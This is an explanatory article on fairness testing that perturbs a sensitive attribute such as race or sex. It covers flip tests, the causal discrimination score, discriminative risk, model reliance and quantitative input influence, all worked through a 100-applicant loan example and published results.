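# Measuring Fairness by Perturbing a Sensitive Attribute

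## What does it mean to measure fairness by disturbing an attribute?

Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a treatment. Under anti-discrimination law, and by most people's sense of justice, characteristics such as sex, race or age should not improperly influence these decisions. Researchers call such characteristics sensitive attributes, or sometimes protected attributes. One family of fairness measures tests a model by disturbing the sensitive attribute in the data and seeing how much the model's output changes.

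### The recipe

A tester runs a trained model on data about people and records its outputs. She then changes the sensitive attribute in the data, reruns the model without retraining it, and summarizes the difference between the two sets of outputs as a number. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, illustrate this with an imaginary bank program that reads a loan applicant's name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount, and answers yes or no. The tester runs it on one application, changes the race, and runs it again. If the program always gives the same answer to the same input, the edit must have caused any change in the decision, because nothing else differed.

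This kind of test doesn't require knowing who deserved a loan. The tester compares the program's two answers only with each other, so she can use applicants whose outcomes aren't known yet, or applicants she has made up.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, put the recipe in a general form. They take a model h, a set of permitted changes to the data, and a distance Δ between the model's predictions before a change and after it. The model is "ε-stable" if

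sup Δ(h; (D, P)) ≤ ε

where D is the original distribution of the data, P is a change applied to it, and "sup" means the largest value over all permitted combinations of the two. A small ε means that none of the permitted changes moves the predictions much. This is a worst-case standard. Many scores in practical use are averages: Bian (2023), in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination*, checks each record for a changed decision and averages the results over the data set, which gives the flip rate. The difference matters to anyone reading the number, since a model can have a very low average and still reverse its decision completely for a few people.

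A tester can't apply the definition without specifying the changes and the distance. In practice, the tester chooses what to change, how to change it, and what to record.

The smallest change a tester can make is to a single record, such as switching one applicant's sex. She can also change the whole column of sex values at once, or keep every person's record intact and change the mix of groups, for example from half women to three quarters women. Text has no column to edit, so she has to rewrite the names, pronouns and descriptions that indicate the attribute. The Alan Turing Institute's *Sensitivity Analysis for Fairness*, a short guide to the technique, extends it to inputs that merely correlate with the attribute, such as by giving a loan applicant a different postcode or replacing a job candidate's typically male name with a typically female one. If a model has no race or sex column,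 such an input may be the only thing available to edit.

**How to change the attribute.** The tester can swap the values of a two-valued attribute, but needs a rule for choosing the new value when there are more than two. Bian's rule moves every member of a disadvantaged group into the privileged group, and each member of the privileged group into a disadvantaged group chosen at random with equal probability. It therefore never compares two disadvantaged groups directly. To change a whole column, the tester can shuffle the existing values among the records or overwrite them all with one value. *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022) uses a change far smaller than a swap. It takes the derivative ∂f_k/∂x_i, the rate at which the model's probability for class k changes when input i changes by a tiny amount, and combines the sizes of these derivatives in a weighted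 sum.

Testers can record different effects of changing the attribute. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores above 0.50, and an edit moves one applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.55. A tester who records only decisions would miss the 0.07 drop, because the applicant is still approved. Some testers record the model's performance instead. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (2024) includes the difference in a performance metric before and after perturbing the data. Accuracy can stay the same even when many decisions change, if as many become right as become wrong. A tester can also record how the change affects a difference between groups.

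The Alan Turing Institute's guide warns that the range of changes and the points of comparison are subjective and can significantly affect the results. Two papers may both report a model's "sensitivity to race" but use the term for different quantities that should not be compared.

### Paired audits

The method is older than machine learning. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) describes the audit study as a field experiment that researchers use mainly to detect discrimination where surveys and interviews would draw socially acceptable answers. In the classic labour-market version, a minority applicant and a white applicant, matched and trained to behave alike, apply for the same job. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, pointed out that matching on height, dialect or dress cannot make two people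 identical, and that the actors know what the study is for. They built instead on earlier British studies that had used written applications. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, to which they randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45 percent. An employer typically received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker, with an African-American-sounding name on one of each, rather than the identical pairs that later accounts often describe. The comparison relies on random assignment, which made the two sets of résumés alike on average. Someone testing a model can submit the same file twice, changing only the sensitive attribute,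 because the first submission does not affect how the model treats the second.

The data-mining paper *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) adapts situation testing, the legal practice of sending in matched pairs, to records of past decisions, which nobody can rerun. Its algorithm finds a person's nearest neighbours in the data, both inside and outside the protected group, and labels the person as discriminated against if the two sets of neighbours fared significantly differently. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) connects the audits, through this work, to present-day algorithmic tools. All of them depend on what lawyers call a comparator, a real or invented person who stands in for the complainant. The standard comparator matches the complainant in everything observable except the sensitive attribute,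 such as a white loan applicant with the same credit score as a non-white one. Counterfactual fairness instead uses a comparator adjusted for whatever the attribute causes.

### The definitions in the background

Perturbation scores compete with, and sometimes claim to capture, several older definitions of fairness. The simplest concerns the group gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

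group gap = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

If a bank lends to 40 percent of applicants over 40 and 30 percent of applicants under 40, the gap is 10 percentage points. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero.

Demographic parity has well-known defects. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that approves the 30 percent of one race with the largest savings and a random 30 percent of another. The gap is zero, although the bank plainly treats the two races differently. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, add that where two groups repay at different rates, demographic parity forbids even a lender with perfect foresight from approving exactly the people who will repay. They propose to look only at those people. In their loan example, applicants who would pay the money back should have the same chance of getting it, whichever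 group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap measures the departure from this standard:

equal opportunity gap = P(approved | group A, would repay) − P(approved | group B, would repay)

The drawback is that someone has to know which applicants would repay a loan. A bank learns this only about the applicants it approved, so it must estimate it for the rest.

Hardt and colleagues call measures like these "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and group membership. An auditor can compute both gaps from a spreadsheet of those three columns, without access to the model. Hardt and colleagues also prove that some situations produce exactly the same spreadsheet even though their variables depend on one another in different ways and people might judge them differently. No oblivious test can tell these situations apart. An auditor who has access to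 the model can get information that the spreadsheet lacks by editing an applicant's race and running the model again.

A different tradition starts from the single person. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write it as

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y. Here d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the task in question, Mx and My are the probabilities of the various outcomes that the model M assigns to them, and D is the distance between those probabilities. On one standard choice of D, two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances of approval that differ by at most 10 percentage points. The hard part is d. Dwork and colleagues want a public measure of similarity, open to debate and perhaps set by a regulator, and they concede that justifying access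 to one is among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

Editing a sensitive attribute avoids the need to design a measure of similarity. Bian argues that a record and its edited copy agree in every non-sensitive input, so the distance between them is zero and the model should treat them alike. The test still depends on a judgement about similarity, which is that an income or a career history means the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. It is also narrower than individual fairness, because it compares each person only with an edited copy of their own record, not with other applicants.

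Proxies complicate all of these measures. A proxy is an input that is not the sensitive attribute but carries information about it, as a postcode often does about race. Hardt and colleagues call the ways of predicting the attribute from other inputs "redundant encodings", and say these are why deleting the attribute from a model's inputs does not work as a safeguard. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's 2016 choice of which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not explicitly consider race, but its decisions correlated with race because other inputs did, and the company reversed course after public protest.

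### One hundred loan applicants

A small invented example lets us compare all these measures on the same numbers. A bank has 100 applicants, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, and knows only each applicant's group and income. Everyone with a high or medium income would repay a loan, and no one with a low income would.

| Group | High income | Medium income | Low income | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
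| A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 of 50 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 of 50 |

Income is a proxy for group here. Someone who guessed "A" for every applicant with a high or medium income and "B" for every applicant with a low income would be right 70 times out of 100, compared with 50 if they guessed by tossing a coin.

The bank considers three rules. Rule 1 approves applicants from both groups if their income is high or medium. Rule 2 approves applicants from A only if their income is high, and applicants from B if it is high or medium. Rule 3 reverses Rule 2, approving applicants from A if their income is high or medium, and applicants from B only if it is high.

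| | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Group gap | Repayers approved, A | Repayers approved, B | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 80% | 40% | 40 points against B | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 20 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 50 points against A |
| Rule 3 | 80% | 20% | 60 points against B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 20 | 50 points against B |

Rule 1 does not use an applicant's group. It approves exactly the 60 people who would repay, as would the lender with perfect foresight that Hardt and colleagues describe. It violates demographic parity because more people in A than in B would repay. Rule 2 achieves demographic parity by refusing 20 members of A who would have repaid. Rule 3 refuses 10 members of B who would have repaid, and B fares worse on both gaps.

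Whether a rule is individually fair depends on how similarity between applicants is measured. If only income counts, two applicants with the same income are at distance zero and must receive the same decision. Rule 1 meets this requirement. Rules 2 and 3 violate it only for the 30 applicants with medium incomes, since all three rules approve everyone with a high income and refuse everyone with a low one. A regulator who thought that a medium income reflected more effort or ability in group B than in group A would choose a different measure, and might then judge Rule 1 unfair.

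## How does a flip test score a model?

The flip test is the simplest form of the recipe and changes only the sensitive attribute in each record. The flip rate is the share of applicants whose decision changes, and we can work it out by hand for the 100 loan applicants.

Only the 30 applicants with medium incomes can flip, and only under Rules 2 and 3, since Rule 1 does not use the group.

| | 20 medium-income applicants in A | 10 medium-income applicants in B | Flip rate |
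|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | approved, still approved as B | approved, still approved as A | 0% |
| Rule 2 | refused, approved as B | approved, refused as A | 30% |
| Rule 3 | approved, refused as B | refused, approved as A | 30% |

Rules 2 and 3 favour opposite groups but have the same flip rate, because every change counts toward the rate, whether the person gains or loses by it. To find out which group a rule favours, a tester has to count gains and losses separately. Under Rule 2, all 20 flipped members of A would gain by belonging to B.

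The rate also depends on who applied. If only two of the 100 applicants had medium incomes, Rule 2 would have a flip rate of 2 percent, although the rule would be the same. A tester can remove this dependence by counting possible inputs instead of people. The bank's form allows six possible inputs, since there are two groups and three income levels. Flipping the group changes Rule 2's answer for two of the six, so the rate is 33 percent no matter who applies.

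### Counting every possible input

Galhotra and colleagues call this second quantity the causal discrimination score. Let K be the set of all possible inputs, S the software and X′ the sensitive attribute or attributes under test. The score is the fraction of inputs k in K for which

there is some k′ in K that differs from k only in X′, with S(k) ≠ S(k′).

The definition assumes a finite list of values for each attribute, so a tester has to sort ages and incomes into bands first.

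The word "some" matters when an attribute has more than two values. For example, a lender might sort applicants into five racial categories, refuse everyone in one of them and approve everyone else. Every possible input counts towards the score, because a refused applicant would get a loan in any other category and an approved applicant would lose the loan in the refused category. The score is 100 percent, although the lender refuses only a fifth of the possible inputs.

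Computing the score exactly means running the software on every input, which is rarely possible. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, work with eight common data sets whose attributes allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ distinct records. Galhotra and colleagues therefore built a tool, Themis, that estimates the score from a sample. The user supplies the software, a description of valid inputs, a confidence level and an acceptable error. Themis then proceeds as follows:

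1. It generates an input at random, with all valid inputs equally likely, and records the software's output.
2. It tries the alternative values of the sensitive attribute, keeping the rest of the input fixed. As soon as one of them changes the output, it counts the input as discriminatory and moves on to a new one.
3. After a minimum number of inputs, it starts computing the margin of error, z√(p(1 − p)/r). Here p is the share of inputs that it has found discriminatory so far, r is the number of inputs, and z is a constant that depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99 percent). It stops when the margin falls below the acceptable error, or when it reaches a maximum number of inputs.

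About 660 random inputs are enough to estimate any model's score to within 5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, and about 240 are enough if the true score is near 10 percent. Sampling is practical because these numbers do not grow with the number of possible inputs. However, the formula works badly when no input in the sample flips. The computed margin of error is then zero, so Themis stops at the minimum sample even though it may have missed a rare flip.

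Themis can also search for every combination of attributes on which a model's score exceeds some threshold. This takes much more work, since 13 attributes form 8,191 combinations and 20 form more than a million. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the score is monotonic, meaning that adding an attribute to the set under test can never lower the score. If changing an applicant's race alters the output, a tester who may change race, age or both can still alter the output by changing race alone. Themis therefore starts with single attributes and skips any set that contains a smaller set already found to exceed the threshold.

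In experiments, this pruning reduced the number of tests for the causal score by a factor of 148 on average. A few very large savings raised that average considerably. The geometric mean was 26, and for some models the factor was only 1.2. Pruning helps most with models that discriminate heavily, because small sets of attributes already exceed the threshold.

### The 2017 tests

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on 20 pieces of software, made by training eight systems in different configurations on two public data sets. Software trained on the first set uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Software trained on the second uses German credit records to predict whether a person's credit is good or bad. Twelve of the 20 came from research on avoiding discrimination, and the other eight were ordinary classifiers. The table gives the causal discrimination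 scores on the census data.

| System | Trained to avoid discrimination by | Score for race | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a fairness constraint | sex | 2.25% | 3.80% |
| | race | 1.13% | 7.20% |
| Decision tree with fairness-aware splits | sex | 38.40% | 11.27% |
| | race | 1.78% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes on altered training data | sex | 2.91% | under 0.01% |
| | race | 0.08% | 34.50% |
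| Decision tree on altered training data | sex | 0.26% | under 0.01% |
| | race | 0.13% | 4.94% |
| Four ordinary classifiers | neither | 0.01% to 2.80% | under 0.01% to 0.32% |

The decision tree with fairness-aware splits that was meant to avoid discrimination by sex changed its answer for 11.27 percent of inputs when Themis changed the sex. Its group gap for sex was only 0.52 percentage points, so comparing approval rates would have shown almost no difference. It was also the most sensitive of all the systems to race. Similarly, the naive Bayes version meant to avoid discrimination by race scored 34.50 percent for sex. Except for logistic regression, the ordinary classifiers generally did better than the fairness-aware ones.

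No score on the credit data exceeded 4 percent. Those records combine sex and marital status in one attribute, so flipping it can change both.

Small differences between these scores mean little because all of the scores are estimates. On the credit data, one ordinary logistic regression had a group gap of 3.94 points and a causal score of 2.41 percent, even though Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group gap cannot exceed the causal score when both are computed exactly over all inputs.

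The scores rose sharply when Themis could change several attributes at once. The decision tree that had scored 11 percent for sex reached 77.2 percent for sex, marital status and race together. The highest score was 98.1 percent, for country of birth and race. The paper's abstract cites this figure, rounded to 98 percent of an "input subdomain", as a failure of techniques for removing discrimination, but in the detailed results it belongs to one of the ordinary classifiers. That classifier scored only 0.05 percent for race alone. The counting rule may explain part of the jump, since the census data list dozens of countries and an input counts if even one combination of country and race reverses the output.

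These are historical results for research software that learned from data on at most 15,500 people. Galhotra and colleagues write that more than 11 percent of "individuals" had their output flipped, but these were inputs that Themis generated from a list of valid values, not the people in the data. A very unusual combination of age, job and country was as likely to appear as a common one, and some combinations may describe nobody.

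For a bank that cares only about its own customers, they define an "apparent" score, which applies the same count to a chosen subset of inputs. Themis can compute it from a list that the user provides, but gives no margin of error, because the result depends on how representative the list is. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, drop the distinction and use "causal discrimination score" for the share of flips in any given set of records, such as a test set. Readers who see the term in a paper therefore have to check which inputs the researchers counted. Zhang and Sun's neural network for the census data had a score of 10.3 percent for sex and a larger group gap of 24.9 points. On the German credit data, the score of 7.8 percent was larger than the gap of 3.1 points.

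### Discriminative risk

Bian counts actual records and calls the result discriminative risk. Write x for a person's non-sensitive attributes, a for the sensitive ones, and ã for their changed values. In the 2026 version of the paper, the score of a model f on n records is

discriminative risk = (1/n) × (number of records for which f(x, a) ≠ f(x, ã)).

With two groups this is simply the flip rate, so the three loan rules have discriminative risks of 0, 30 and 30 percent.

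With more than two groups, the result depends on how the tester chooses ã. Bian's rule moves disadvantaged people to the privileged group and privileged people to a random disadvantaged one. Suppose the five racial categories in the lender example are equally large, and the one the lender refuses is disadvantaged. The decision changes for everyone in the refused category, which is 20 percent of applicants. Members of the other three disadvantaged categories move to the privileged one and keep their loans. Privileged applicants each have a one in four chance of being moved to the refused category, which adds 5 percent on average. The discriminative risk is therefore about 25 percent, compared with a causal discrimination score of 100 percent. The random draw also makes the risk vary from run to run, which Bian acknowledges as a limitation.

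If there are several sensitive attributes, Bian applies the rule to each of them. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes*, which Bian co-wrote, notes that the measure handles them "as a whole", so there is one score for sex and race together. This can hide discrimination. Suppose a lender gives one point for being a man and one for being white, and approves only applicants with two points. The rule turns a white woman into a non-white man, who also has one point and gets no loan. If the four combinations of sex and race are equally common, discriminative risk is 50 percent. Themis would try changing each attribute separately as well as both together, and would find that every applicant's decision can change.

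*FairSHAP* (Bian, 2025) redefines discriminative risk for a two-valued attribute as the absolute difference between the model's outputs for the two values, so a change in an applicant's score counts even if the decision stays the same. To reduce this difference, FairSHAP identifies the values in the training data that contribute most to it and replaces them with values from similar people in the other group. The developer then trains a new model on the modified data.

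**Sampling error.** A test set is only a sample of the people a model will judge. Bian uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ measured risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 1,000 records and 95 percent confidence, the last term is about 0.039. A tester who measures a discriminative risk of 4 percent can be 95 percent confident that the true figure is below about 8 percent. Small data sets support much weaker conclusions. The Ricci data set, which Bian uses, covers 118 firefighters who took promotion exams, and each test set contains about 24 of them, so the term rises to 0.25. The inequality also assumes that the records are independent draws from the population of interest, which may not be true of a bank's past applicants.

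Published scores vary by more than sampling error can explain. Both of Bian's papers test LightGBM, a popular method for building models from many decision trees, and both define discriminative risk the same way. The 2026 paper reports a risk of 4.2 percent on the German credit data, about 0.1 percent on the census data and zero on Ricci. The other paper reports 34.4, 15.4 and 52.2 percent on the same three datasets. Something in the data preparation, the training or the perturbation must differ, and a reader cannot compare scores across papers without knowing what it is.

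Bian also investigates whether combining several models reduces discriminative risk. Suppose ten classifiers vote on a loan, seven for and three against. If changing the applicant's sex switches one vote, the majority still approves. It takes at least two switched votes to produce a tie. In general, the majority is lost only if the share of votes that switch is at least half the winning margin. The margin here is 0.4, so at least 0.2 of the votes must switch.

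Bian uses this to derive upper limits on the risk of the whole ensemble. In simplified form, if every vote has a margin of at least γ, the ensemble's risk is at most 2/γ times the average risk of its members. A margin cannot exceed 1, so this limit is at least double the members' average risk and can't guarantee that voting lowers the risk.

A second limit is 4/γ² times the rate at which two randomly chosen members flip on the same record. It can guarantee an improvement if the margins are wide and the members flip on different records. For example, if a large ensemble's margins are at least 0.8 and its members each flip independently on 5 percent of records, its risk is at most about 1.6 percent. Voting usually helped in Bian's experiments, but Bian concedes that biases cancel out less obviously than errors do.

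### Does the score track discrimination?

Ideally, a fairness measure would be validated against the true amount of discrimination in each model, but *Approximating Discrimination Within Models* acknowledges that nobody knows that amount. Bian instead uses the change in a model's accuracy when the sensitive attributes change, reasoning that a drop in accuracy points to hidden discrimination. Across five data sets, discriminative risk correlated with this change more strongly than three group measures did. These were the group gap, the equal opportunity gap and the predictive parity gap, which compares how often favourable predictions are right in each group. Bian concludes that discriminative risk better captures differences in treatment that the sensitive attributes cause.

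The comparison favours discriminative risk because both it and the change in accuracy are computed from the same edited records. Accuracy cannot change on a record whose prediction stays the same, so the change in accuracy cannot exceed the flip rate. The three group measures use only the original predictions, so they have no such built-in connection to the change in accuracy.

On some data, the change in accuracy nearly equals the discriminative risk. In the 2025 results for the Ricci data, LightGBM was right about 99.6 percent of the time, so almost any changed prediction had to be a new mistake. Its accuracy changed by 52.21 percentage points, and its discriminative risk was 0.5221.

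The loan rules show why a change in accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination. Flipping everyone's group lowers the number of correct decisions under Rule 3 from 90 of the 100 applicants to 80. It raises the number under Rule 2 from 80 to 90, even though Rule 2 plainly discriminates. The 20 members of A whom Rule 2 wrongly refused now get loans, while 10 creditworthy members of B lose theirs. Bian's correlation therefore shows that two effects of the same edit tend to go together, which is weak evidence that discriminative risk measures fairness in any wider sense. A more informative test would use models with discrimination that the researchers had built in, so that they knew the right answer in advance.

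### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Many later testing tools have a different aim from Themis, which Du and Chen describe as finding as many unique discriminatory inputs as possible. They count each one as a "fairness bug". Random sampling is slow at this because a model may flip on only a small fraction of inputs. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (2022) explains that search tools assume discriminatory inputs lie close to one another. Aequitas, the first of these tools, begins by exploring at random. When it finds an input on which the model flips, it changes that input's non-sensitive attributes and tests the neighbours. *FairLint-DL* (2026) lists five tools of this general kind that need no access to the model's internals, and five that use its gradients or neuron activity to guide the search.

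The inputs such a search returns are not a representative sample of any population. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* demonstrates this directly.

 

The 2018 paper presents a method that identifies inputs that would lead a model down a different path to its decision and tests those first. With a limit of 1,000 tests, an average of 43.9 percent of the inputs it generated on four benchmarks were discriminatory. Without the directed part of the search, the average fell to 25.2 percent. Because the percentage depends on the search method, neither figure measures how often the models discriminate. Similarly, under Rule 2, a tool that learned to test only medium incomes would find that the decision flips in 100 percent of its tests, although it flips for only 30 percent of applicants.

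Raw counts are even harder to interpret, because a higher count can come from a better tool, a longer search or a more discriminatory model. Du and Chen's method, CausalFT, adds causal information to existing search tools, and it increased the number of bugs found in 1,209 of 1,296 experimental cases, by as many as 420. But finding 420 inputs out of millions or quadrillions doesn't measure how many real applicants a model would treat differently. CausalFT also relaxes the definition of a discriminatory input by letting the two records in a pair differ in one closely related attribute as well as the sensitive one, for example in marital status as well as age, so some of its extra bugs may not be strict flips. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that such methods typically report the existence of discriminatory inputs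 without measuring disparities between groups.

Such a search still helps developers, who can examine the cases it finds and try to correct the model. Some tools also report a rate. Aequitas uses the cases it generates to estimate the proportion of discriminatory inputs, and *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports the percentage of records in a data set that are discriminatory.

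*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates the range of outputs that a neural network can produce for a whole block of inputs at once, instead of sampling inputs. If the range is too wide to show whether changing the protected attribute could change the classification, the method divides the block into smaller ones. It then reports the percentage of individuals for whom it has proved that the classification cannot change. That percentage is a guaranteed minimum, because the method may not find a proof for everyone whose classification would stay the same.

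## What does shuffling or overwriting the attribute column show?

A tester can also change the whole sensitive column, either by shuffling its values among the records or by overwriting them all with a single value. Testers who use these methods often record how the model's performance changes rather than which people get a different decision.

### Shuffling the loan applicants

The 100 loan applicants divide evenly between the two groups, so a shuffle gives each of them a 50 percent chance of receiving the other group's label. Applicants whose label stays the same get the same decision as before. On average, a shuffle therefore changes half as many decisions as a flip test.

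| | Decisions changed, on average | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Rule 2 | 15 | 80% | 85% |
| Rule 3 | 15 | 90% | 85% |

Accuracy here is the share of correct decisions, meaning approvals of applicants who would repay and refusals of those who would not. Rule 2 wrongly refuses the 20 medium-income applicants in A. After a shuffle, about 10 of them are labeled B and get loans, while about 5 of the 10 medium-income applicants in B are labeled A and lose theirs. The bank therefore corrects about 10 mistakes and makes about 5 new ones. Under Rule 3, after the same shuffle, 10 creditworthy members of A lose their loans and 5 creditworthy members of B gain loans.

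A shuffle has less effect when one group is much larger than the other. If 90 of the 100 applicants belonged to one group, only 18 percent of the labels would change on average.

Overwriting removes the randomness, but the result depends on which value the tester picks. Under Rule 3, recording everyone as A changes 10 decisions and raises accuracy to 100 percent, because the bank now lends to the medium-income members of B it used to refuse. Recording everyone as B changes 20 decisions and lowers accuracy to 70 percent. Rule 2 gives the same counts, but accuracy falls to 70 percent when everyone is recorded as A and rises to 100 percent when everyone is recorded as B.

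### Permutation importance and model reliance

Statisticians use shuffling to rank a model's inputs by importance. Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column, leaves the others alone, and records how much accuracy the model loses. That loss is the input's permutation importance. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the idea to any model and call the result model reliance:

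model reliance = e_switch / e_orig

Here e_orig is the model's average loss, or error, on the real data. To get e_switch, they give each person the sensitive attribute of someone else and average the loss over all possible pairs:

e_switch = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ L(f; y_j, a_i, x_j), summed over all pairs of different people i and j

In this formula, f is the model, L is the loss, y_j is person j's true outcome, x_j is the rest of their record, and a_i is the sensitive attribute of person i. Because the formula uses every pair, the result does not depend on one random shuffle. For 100 applicants, there are 9,900 pairs. With larger data sets, a tester can save time by splitting the records into two halves and swapping the attribute values between them.

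A model reliance of 2 means the loss doubles when the attribute becomes uninformative, and 1 means the loss stays the same. If we count each wrong decision as a loss of 1, Rule 3's model reliance is about 1.5, because its mistakes rise from 10 to 15. Rule 2's is about 0.75, because its mistakes fall from 20 to 15. Rule 1 makes no mistakes, so its ratio would be zero divided by zero. Fisher and colleagues note that a tester can instead use the difference between the two losses, which is zero for Rule 1.

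Fisher and colleagues find reliance values below 1 difficult to interpret. Such values can arise when a model gets the direction of the relationship between the attribute and the outcome wrong. Rule 2 does this by being stricter with group A, even though A's members are twice as likely to repay. Fisher and colleagues add that in many such cases a model with a reliance of 1 would perform at least as well. Rule 1 ignores the group and makes no mistakes.

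The change in performance measures how much a model's accuracy relies on the attribute, not how much the model harms people. Rule 3 has higher model reliance than Rule 2, even though it wrongly refuses only 10 people and Rule 2 wrongly refuses 20.

Shuffling can also create records of people who could not exist, such as female husbands in census data that list both sex and family role. Fisher and colleagues propose an alternative called conditional model reliance, which swaps the attribute's values only between people who match on every other input. This keeps the altered records realistic and isolates the information that the model can get only from the attribute. Exact matches are rare in data with many inputs, so they also propose weighting the pairs or using regression to predict the attribute from the other inputs.

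This alternative has a drawback for fairness testing, which the loan rules illustrate. Suppose we shuffle group labels only among applicants with the same income. Of the 30 medium-income applicants, 20 still have an A label, though not all the same 20. Rule 2 therefore still refuses 20 applicants who would repay, and Rule 3 still refuses 10. Both rules have a conditional model reliance of 1, even though about 13 decisions change on average. Income alone determines who repays in this example, so a rule cannot become more accurate by also using group. A tester who looked only at conditional reliance would conclude that neither rule relied on group.

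### The recidivism example

Fisher and colleagues applied model reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The tool is proprietary, so they could not rerun it on altered records. Instead, they trained models to imitate the violent recidivism scores COMPAS had given 3,373 African-American and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The models' inputs were age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race, and sex.

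They trained a reference model on 500 of the defendants and tested it on the rest. Shuffling race and sex together increased its error by 9 percent, a model reliance of 1.09. Shuffling the other three inputs together gave a model reliance of 2.78.

A different imitation might fit COMPAS almost as well and rely on race much more. Fisher and colleagues therefore searched a class of models for those with an error at most about 10 percent above the reference model's. Among these models, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on the other three inputs ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. After allowing for sampling error, they put the upper end for race and sex at 1.73. They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score, and possibly none.

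This conclusion assumes that at least one model in their class relies on race and sex, or on proxies missing from the data, as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime. Shuffling the race column leaves this proxy unchanged. Because the models' task was to reproduce COMPAS scores, a reliance of 1.09 is not evidence of whether the scores were accurate or whom they harmed.

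For comparison, Fisher and colleagues removed race and sex from the data and retrained the model. The new model's error was 0.94 times the original's, so it did slightly better without them. A retrained model can learn to get some of the missing information from other inputs, so retraining shows whether the training method needs the attribute, while shuffling alone shows whether the existing model relies on it. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, also retrain after shuffling an input, and record the change in a fairness measure. Their score can help a developer choose inputs for a new model, but a bank has to test the model it already uses without retraining it.

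### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, let the tester choose what to record. They call this the quantity of interest, Q. It can be one person's decision, a group's approval rate, or the gap between two groups. The influence of input i is

influence(i) = Q(original data) − Q(data with input i redrawn at random)

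Redrawing gives each person a value picked independently from those in the data. On average it has the same effect as a shuffle.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the formula with a moving company whose software takes gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs. The software approves 20 percent of female applicants. An analyst replaces the gender of every woman with a random value, and the approval rate stays at 20 percent. When the analyst randomizes lifting ability instead, the rate rises. Gender correlates with the software's decisions but has no influence on those about women, because the software uses only lifting ability.

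If the quantity of interest is each person's decision, the average influence is the probability that redrawing the attribute changes that decision. For the three loan rules, this probability is 0, 15 and 15 percent, respectively. Unlike in a change in accuracy, gains and losses cannot cancel out in this measure.

Datta and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the census data. The average influence of gender ranged from 1.2 percent for a random forest to 4.4 percent for a support vector machine. When they trained classifiers without gender as an input, its influence was necessarily zero, but the correlation between gender and the predictions of a logistic regression barely fell, from 0.218 to 0.215.

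They also built discrimination into the decisions to test the measure, a kind of check missing from Bian's validation of discriminative risk. They assigned people ZIP codes at random and gave a negative decision to everyone in the protected group who lived in certain codes. As the share of these discriminatory codes grew, the influence of gender increased almost linearly. This is good evidence that the measure tracks discrimination that depends directly on the attribute. However, it was an easy case because randomly assigned ZIP codes could not serve as a proxy for gender.

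Redrawing one column can miss effects that appear only when two columns change together. Suppose a bank approves only older people with high incomes. Changing only the age or only the income of a young person with a low income makes no difference, but changing both can get them a loan. In one classifier that Datta and colleagues trained on the census data, changing any single input could not alter the outcome for more than half of 19,537 people. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw several inputs together. To divide the joint effect among the inputs, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each input adds over every possible order of redrawing them.

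Datta and colleagues present their measure as a diagnostic tool and write that it "does not suggest any normative definition of fairness". A tester who finds that an attribute has an influence of 15 percent still has to decide whether the model should use it.

### FairPipes

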